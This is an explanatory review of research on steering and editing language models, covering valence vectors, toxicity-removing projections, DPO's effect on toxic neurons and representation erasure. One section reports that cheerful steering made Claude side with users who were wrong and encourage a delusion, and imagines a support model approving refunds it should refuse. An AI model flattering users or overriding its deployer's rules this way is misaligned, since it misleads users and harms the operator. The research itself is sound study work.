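To test whether the cache records the model's own mood, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them. Steering her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested. In conversations with both visitors, steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The simplest reading is that the vector marks the place as good or bad for anyone.

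The valence direction seems to be readable well before it has much influence on this kind of choice. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B and found almost identical valence vectors at all four, with cosines above 0.995. But the effect on choices was small in the base model, grew somewhat after training on example conversations, and reached nearly its full size only after preference training with DPO. Part of the change could be that a base model is bad at answering questions in a chat, although this is less plausible for the stage just before DPO.

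In a last experiment, OLMo had a tool that removed the steering. It used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under full negative steering, compared with about 7 percent for random vectors and 4 to 5 percent for positive ones. Another tool let it give itself positive steering, but it didn't use that one significantly more often than when no steering was imposed. OLMo could see the gloomy text it had just written, so this experiment, unlike the zone experiments, can't distinguish a response to the words from a response to hidden traces.

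Berg and Kaiser are cautious about what this implies for the welfare of AI systems. They argue that the behaviour meets some of the criteria biologists use to identify good and bad states in animals, which also seek out the good states and try to escape the bad ones. But they think no behavioural test can settle whether any experience accompanies the behaviour.

### When a cheerful vector changes a decision

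In the Claude study, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users who were wrong. In the example of the paintings that predict the future, the "loving" vector produced a warm reply that encouraged the delusion. Steering away from these emotions made the replies less compliant but harsher. A company that steers its customer-service model towards "happy" to make replies friendlier might therefore find that the model also approves refunds it should refuse, even if satisfaction scores rise.

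Turning the vector off before the model makes a decision would only partly remove its influence. The cheerful words would remain in the conversation, and in most of Berg and Kaiser's models the cache also kept a trace of the steering. Running the conversation through the model again without the vector would remove the trace in the cache but require some extra computation. To remove the influence of the words, the company would have to let the model decide from the facts of the case alone and steer only the sentences that announce the decision.

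## Changing the weights by editing and training

A model with changed weights runs like any other, without the extra code that steering needs to intervene at every token. Researchers change the weights by editing a few matrices with a formula or by training the model on more examples. Nearly all of this work aims to reduce toxicity, so it provides only indirect evidence about profanity and very little about sentiment.

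### Projecting directions out of a matrix

A simple permanent edit takes a matrix W that writes to the residual stream and stops it from writing along unwanted directions. If v₁ to v_k are perpendicular directions of length one, then

P = Σᵢ vᵢ vᵢᵀ

W′ = (I − P)W

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the unwanted directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Multiplying a vector by I − P therefore removes the unwanted part and keeps the rest. Multiplying an MLP's output matrix by I − P does this to every value vector.

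With v = (0.6, 0.8) again, the value vector (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). These are the same numbers as when ablating an activation, but this edit removes less because it only stops this one MLP from writing along v. Anything earlier layers wrote along v stays in the residual stream, and attention heads can still add more.

The change to the matrix is −PW, which has rank at most k. An MLP output matrix in GPT-2 medium contains about 4.2 million numbers. A rank-two edit can change all of them, but it alters the layer's output along only two of 1,024 directions. Millidge and Black's deletion of a singular vector is the special case of this edit in which v is one of the matrix's output singular vectors.

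Projecting out a sentiment axis would stop the layer from writing either praise or complaint along it, so the model might become blander without becoming more cheerful. To steer the model permanently, researchers can add αv to a layer's bias, a fixed vector that GPT-2's MLPs add to their output at every token.

### Removing a toxic subspace from GPT-2

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, chose the directions by comparing pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They recorded one vector per text at each layer and subtracted the non-toxic vector from the toxic one, which mostly cancels what the two texts have in common. The differences form a matrix T₀ with one row per pair. They then removed the direction of μ, the average non-toxic vector, because it mainly represents punctuation and very common words:

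T = T₀(I − μμᵀ / ‖μ‖²)

The SVD of T gives the directions along which the pairs differ most. Uppaal and colleagues projected the top two directions out of the MLP output matrices in GPT-2 medium, from layer 11 upwards. In four larger models, they removed ten directions.

The first singular vector for layer 14, projected onto the vocabulary, gave strong swear words and sexual insults. The second gave "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid", "goddamn" and another swear word. The third and fourth gave topic words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization".

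Uppaal and colleagues label the first two vectors toxic, but "really" and "kinda" are informal words that often add or soften emphasis, and neither is toxic or profane. The non-toxic texts come from Wikipedia, so the pairs probably differ in formality as well as toxicity. Removing the second vector may therefore make the model less casual as well as less profane.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 medium, with toxicity scored by an automated classifier called Detoxify.

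| Version of the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| DPO with 2,000 pairs | 36.36% | 29.86 |
| Projection with 500 pairs | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| Projection without first removing μ | 9.91% | 94.89 |

The projection reduced toxicity by 44 percent with a quarter of the data. But the comparison favours the projection, because DPO improves with more examples. Lee and colleagues trained on about 6,700 pairs and reduced GPT-2's toxicity by 54 percent, although they used a different classifier.

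Omitting the step that protects μ produces the model with the lowest toxicity, but the edit then also removes information about common words and breaks the model. It completes "Bloody" with "Sunday" followed by repeated fragments of code.

The projection is remarkably insensitive to wrong labels. Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic texts in half of the pairs, and the edit worked almost as well as before. The reason is that the singular vectors depend only on

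TᵀT = Σᵢ tᵢ tᵢᵀ

where tᵢ is the difference for pair i. Swapping the texts changes tᵢ to −tᵢ, and the two minus signs cancel in the product. But this also means that the method has no notion of which text is the toxic one. It removes whatever varies most between the two members of a pair, so badly matched pairs would do more harm than wrong labels.

### A rank-one edit that responds to the input

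Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, published a different low-rank edit in May 2026. It is meant to act mainly when the input looks toxic. They average the activations entering a matrix for toxic prompts (μ_T) and for neutral ones (μ_N), take the difference δ = μ_T − μ_N, and compute

W′ = W − α δ μ_Tᵀ / ‖μ_T‖²

For each input h, the edit subtracts a correction proportional to h · μ_T. The edited layers are those where toxic prompts produce much larger gradients than neutral ones.

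As printed, the formula doesn't fit an MLP's output matrix. δ has one number for each neuron, while the correction needs one for each dimension of the residual stream. The code presumably uses Wδ instead. In that case, α = 1 gives

W′μ_T = Wμ_T − W(μ_T − μ_N) = Wμ_N

so the average toxic input produces the output of the average neutral one. With α = 2, the output goes past neutral by as much as it was originally on the toxic side. With α = 20 and no other limit on the edit, it goes 19 times as far.

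The table gives results for edits to MLP layers. LlamaGuard and PolyGuard are safety classifiers, and the percentages are the shares of outputs that each one flags.

| Model | Layers edited | α | LlamaGuard | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4 → 0% | 28.2 → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2 → 1.0% | 37.8 → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10 | 2 | 4.4 → 3.0% | 44.6 → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
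| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6 → 2.6% | 44.8 → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2 → 0% | 39.8 → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 outputs per test. Beniwal and Singh call the Gemma edit their best case because it eliminated everything LlamaGuard flagged, which was probably two outputs. The edit's improvement on PolyGuard could also be chance, but TinyLlama's drop of nearly 15 points is too large to be chance.

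In the last row, the edit destroyed the model, and neither classifier flagged any of the resulting nonsense. The same settings also destroyed Gemma, but PolyGuard flagged 21 percentage points more of its outputs than before the edit. Toxicity scores are therefore of little use once perplexity has risen this far.

Beniwal and Singh expect neutral inputs to pass through almost unchanged because they assume these inputs are nearly perpendicular to μ_T. That seems unlikely, since average activations usually share a large common component, which is why Uppaal and colleagues had to protect μ. A neutral input with the same length as μ_T and a cosine of 0.9 with it would receive 90 percent of the correction. Removing the shared component from the detector first would probably make the edit more selective.

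Their data are better suited to studying profanity than their measurements are. The edit uses ParaDetox, whose sentence pairs have the same meaning but differ in toxicity, so the pairs should differ less in subject and style than Uppaal and colleagues' do. The classifiers, however, detect categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. They also gave conflicting results for edits to attention layers, which improved the outputs according to LlamaGuard and worsened them according to PolyGuard. Counting swear words in the outputs would be an easy way to show whether the edit affected profanity.

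### Better results from the wrong layers

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, first tried to find which layers of GPT-2-XL were responsible for toxic text. They collected about 1,300 prompts that look fairly harmless but tend to draw toxic continuations. In each prompt, they disturbed the model's representation of the most toxic phrase, which made the toxic next word less likely. They then restored the original activations in one part of the model at a time. Restoring them in the first six MLP layers raised the word's probability the most.

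They edited the model with MEMIT, a method for changing facts that a model has memorised, such as which city a landmark is in. They used it to replace the toxic continuation with either a fixed refusal or the first word of a harmless answer.

| Layers edited | New continuation | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62.86% | 78.18 |
| Several random layers | fixed refusal | 28.61% | 106.06 |
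| Several located layers | fixed refusal | 53.42% | 105.63 |
| Several random layers | first harmless word | 45.78% | 129.00 |
| Several located layers | first harmless word | 57.40% | 98.88 |

Editing randomly chosen layers reduced toxic outputs the most, from 62.86 to 28.61 percent. When Das and colleagues edited the layers they had identified, toxic outputs fell by only about nine points, at almost the same perplexity. Das and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result for facts, which found that knowing which layer seems to hold a fact doesn't reliably show which one to edit.

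The identified layers were more useful for deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without supplying a replacement. In a test on 100 prompts, deletion in those layers left 22.25 percent of outputs toxic, with a perplexity of 102.38. Deletion in randomly chosen early layers left 19.41 percent toxic but raised perplexity to 125.94.

Das and colleagues didn't test these edits on other prompts, so the model may only have learned a new response to the prompts used for the edits, without losing anything more general. A fixed refusal also replaces the whole reply, including any harmless content.

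### From subtracting toxicity to training against it

An older way to change the weights doesn't require finding the right layer. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxic task vector, the change in weights produced by training on toxic text, from GPT-2 Large. That training determined where the edit changed the model. Unlike a projection, a task vector needn't be low-rank, and it can affect what every part of the model reads as well as what it writes.

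DPO also produces a parameter difference, which researchers can examine afterwards. It starts with a prompt w, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|w) / π₀(y₊|w)] − β log [π(y₋|w) / π₀(y₋|w)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

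Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations normally. For the rejected ones, they pushed its activations in the direction of their toxicity probe. Because the training data depended on the probe, it isn't surprising that DPO moved the model away from the probe's direction.

### How DPO can leave the toxic vectors in place

DPO reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama 2. Yet Lee and colleagues found that every parameter vector, including the value vectors that promote swear words and insults, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Since those value vectors were still there, the original behaviour was recoverable.

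In GPT-2, DPO reduced the activation of the toxic neurons by adding a small offset to the residual stream that reaches them. Lee and colleagues traced this offset to many tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers.

Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They could still produce it because most GPT-2 neurons have a slightly negative activation when they are inactive, which reverses the direction of what their value vectors add. Suppose 50,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.0002 along some direction. Together they add 50,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.0002) = 1 unit along it, although no single vector has changed noticeably.

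The pattern was different in Llama 2, whose neurons multiply two numbers computed from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. After DPO, both numbers were smaller for the toxic neurons, so those neurons contributed less.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO reduces toxicity by teaching a model to avoid activating its toxic vectors, which remain in place. Other neurons changed at the same time, so avoiding these vectors may not account for most of the improvement.

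### Measuring the contribution of toxic neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) measured that contribution in four models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, was a co-author. They trained each model with DPO and recorded every neuron's average activation while the model continued 1,199 toxic prompts. They then set only the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO averages. If DPO works mainly through these neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect.

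They calculated the share as

share = (toxicity before − toxicity after patching) / (toxicity before − toxicity after DPO)

For GPT-2, this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or about 24 percent. Yang and colleagues used the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. They also tested a narrower group of neurons, each with at least one toxic word among its top ten tokens.

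| Model | Before | 256 neurons patched | After DPO | Share from the 256 | Neurons with a toxic top-ten token | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |

GPT-2, where most of the readable swear-word neurons have been found, is an outlier. Its 59 readable neurons account for nearly a fifth of DPO's effect, compared with 2 percent or less for those in the three newer models.

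The measurement may be inaccurate because a neuron for swearing probably fires strongly at a few tokens and hardly at all at others, and a constant average can't reproduce that pattern. But the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be most of the effect rather than 2.5 percent.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues then looked at all the neurons that made the model's output less toxic after DPO, as measured along the probe's direction w. A neuron with activation m and value vector v contributes m(v · w) along this direction. Since v hardly changes, the contribution can fall in four ways, depending on the signs of v · w and m. This table illustrates each with invented numbers.

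| Value vector | Activation before DPO | v · w | Change in m | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | positive | 2 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Toxic | negative | 2 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.20 → −0.24 |
| Anti-toxic | positive | −2 | 0.10 → 0.12 | −0.20 → −0.24 |
| Anti-toxic | negative | −2 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.20 → 0.16 |

Lee and colleagues' account covered only neurons like those in the top row, which made up just 6.9 percent of the neurons that reduced toxicity in GPT-2. About 51 percent belonged in the last row, where an anti-toxic vector with a negative activation had been adding a little toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group made up about a quarter.

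When one anti-toxic neuron in layer 11 of GPT-2 has a negative activation, it slightly promotes words including "darn", "kidding", "freaking" and a mild swear word. These are among the top tokens when the sign of the neuron's value vector is reversed, so someone who read only the top of the original word list would miss them.

When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups together, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. But the groups are partly a matter of definition, because every neuron that lowers its contribution must belong to one of them, and the signs determine which way its activation moved. Across the models, a little over half of the neurons (52 to 58 percent) lowered their contributions, and the rest raised them. Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that lowered their contributions, which left out the increases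 that partly cancel those reductions in the real DPO model.

They also tried to get the same effect without DPO by changing the activations of about half the neurons by 1 percent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models. Such small changes can matter because large positive and negative contributions normally cancel. If 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.1 and another 10,000 each contribute −0.1, the total is zero, but strengthening the first group by 1 percent and weakening the second by 1 percent raises it to 20. The experiment shows that small changes spread across many neurons are enough to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't by itself show that every such change in the DPO model has a purpose.

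In one version of this experiment, the direction came from the embeddings of five positive words ("hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome") and five swear words or vulgar terms. This direction worked nearly as well as the probe, although one strong setting badly damaged Llama's fluency. So a direction made largely from profanity can reduce toxicity in general, which is useful for detoxifying a model but is evidence against the direction being selective for swearing.

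Patching the four groups also slightly reduced language quality. The overlap between GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations fell from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas it was 0.195 after DPO.

### Why earlier drafts gave 31.8 and 4.9 percent

Two earlier versions of this work measured how much of the shift along a toxicity probe came from the toxic neurons. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reported 31.8 percent, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reported 4.9 percent. The published range of 2.5 to 24 percent instead describes how much the toxicity score of the generated text changed.

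These measures can disagree. A neuron may move the residual stream along the probe's direction without changing the next word, or it may trigger later neurons that have a much larger effect. The published figures are more relevant to what users would read.

The abstracts don't explain why the numbers in two drafts differ so much when both were obtained with a probe. The numbers may have different denominators. Suppose the helpful neurons lower the total by 100 units, including 5 from toxic neurons, and the remaining neurons raise it by 84. The toxic neurons then account for 5 percent of the gross reduction but 31 percent of the net reduction of 16. The set of neurons counted as toxic may also have differed between the drafts.

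### What this means for locating toxicity

Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 cut GPT-2's toxicity by a third in Lee and colleagues' steering test, yet 256 such neurons account for less than a quarter of DPO's effect. Suppressing a neuron can reduce toxicity even if DPO works mainly by other means, and DPO may make small changes across many more neurons.

A value vector can therefore have a clear word list and a strong effect when researchers remove it, while contributing little to what training changes. Each of these properties needs its own measurement. Similarly, Berg and Kaiser's work on valence found that the valence direction in OLMo barely changed during training while its influence on the model's choices grew.

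That training spreads its changes over many neurons doesn't mean that it spreads them over many directions. Uppaal and colleagues calculated the first step DPO would take on GPT-2's MLP output matrices, and checked how much of this step G lay in the toxic subspace:

‖PG‖ / ‖G‖

For a random matrix and a subspace covering two of 1,024 dimensions, this ratio would be about √(2/1024), or 0.04. The real steps overlapped with the subspace substantially more than random ones did, especially in later layers and with more training pairs. Thousands of neurons can each change a little along the same few directions. This might also explain why the projection worked well, since it edits every value vector in a layer without having to find the toxic ones.

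The overlap is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the researchers derived both the subspace and the DPO step from the same kind of paired text. It also doesn't imply that there is a single toxicity direction. Yang and colleagues replaced their probe with three directions obtained by SVD from toxic value vectors in GPT-2. Most neurons then no longer fitted into one group, because the same value vector could be toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another. A single toxicity score would not show, for example, that a neuron promotes sexual terms while discouraging swear words.

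### Training representations token by token

If DPO leaves toxic vectors in place, another approach is to train the model to stop representing toxic and non-toxic text differently. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, February 2026) proposed REPO, which works on the activations at each token. Earlier, *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Mengru Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an edit, learned from a single example, that made toxic parameters themselves somewhat less toxic.

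They start with the same kind of data as DPO, in which every prompt has a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They attach a small classifier, the discriminator, to the model's last layer and train it to tell from a single token's activation which kind of text it came from. At the same time, they train the language model to make the discriminator fail:

minimise α L_keep − (1 − α) L_disc

L_disc is the discriminator's error, which the language model is trained to increase. L_keep measures how far the language model's predictions on non-toxic text have moved from the original model's. Without L_keep, the language model could increase the discriminator's error by making all its own activations the same, which would destroy its ability to write.

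The last layer's activation determines the next-token scores, so if the activation after an insult is similar to the one after a polite phrase, the model should continue as if the text had been polite. Working on single tokens also avoids averaging, which can hide a lone swear word.

On held-out prompts from the same dataset, REPO reduced the toxicity score of GPT-2 small to 0.096, and DPO reduced it to 0.151. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also report that the original toxicity was harder to restore after REPO than after the other methods they tested.

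The REPO paper describes the method's changes to the model as deep and localised. It compares the model before and after training, layer by layer and token by token, and looks separately at the ten neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe and at ten non-toxic neurons. It concludes that REPO edits the neurons that encode toxicity and leaves most other behaviour unchanged. It attributes the depth of the changes to training on activations, and their precision to treating each token separately.

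The published comparisons of individual neurons use a single toxic prompt and measure how the neurons behave rather than how their weights changed. A neuron's activation can change because training altered its input vector or because the residual stream reaching it has changed. Lee and colleagues drew this distinction for DPO. Comparing the toxic neurons' weights before and after REPO, with equally active neurons as a control, would show how much REPO edits them.

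Fooling one discriminator also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a different or larger classifier might still find it. If it is gone, the model may be worse at recognising abuse, as with damped neurons. REPO's measures of general ability, perplexity and word overlap on Wikipedia text, wouldn't reveal that problem.

### Training on swearing alone

In all these experiments, the toxic examples combine swearing with insults, sexual language or threats, so the results can't show whether a model would learn profanity as a set of words or as part of a broader manner of writing. Fine-tuning a model on answers that contain swearing but are otherwise accurate, friendly and harmless could separate these two possibilities.

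The comparison needs a second copy of the model, trained on the same answers without the swear words. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives

τ_swear = θ_profane − θ_clean

Much of what both copies learned from the answers themselves, such as their facts and length, should cancel out. Ilharco and colleagues' toxic task vector has no such control, so it includes everything the toxic comments had in common.

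The important tests would use prompts unlike the training examples. If the profane copy swears more but is just as accurate, kind to users and careful with dangerous requests, the training has changed little beyond vocabulary and register. If it also becomes hostile or careless, the model must associate swearing with those traits. In the Claude experiments, steering away from "calm" made the model swear, which gives some reason to expect a connection. But this shows only that agitation can lead to swearing, and the reverse may not hold.

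Training a model to swear might have a milder effect, mainly making it more casual, since "damn" appeared with "really" and "kinda" in Uppaal and colleagues' second singular vector. A third copy, trained on equally friendly answers in clean slang, would help separate the effect of swearing from that of informality. Researchers could then project each copy's weight changes onto the vocabulary, as Dar and colleagues did for film reviews, and check whether the profane copy's lists contain anything other than swear words that is missing from the slang copy's lists.
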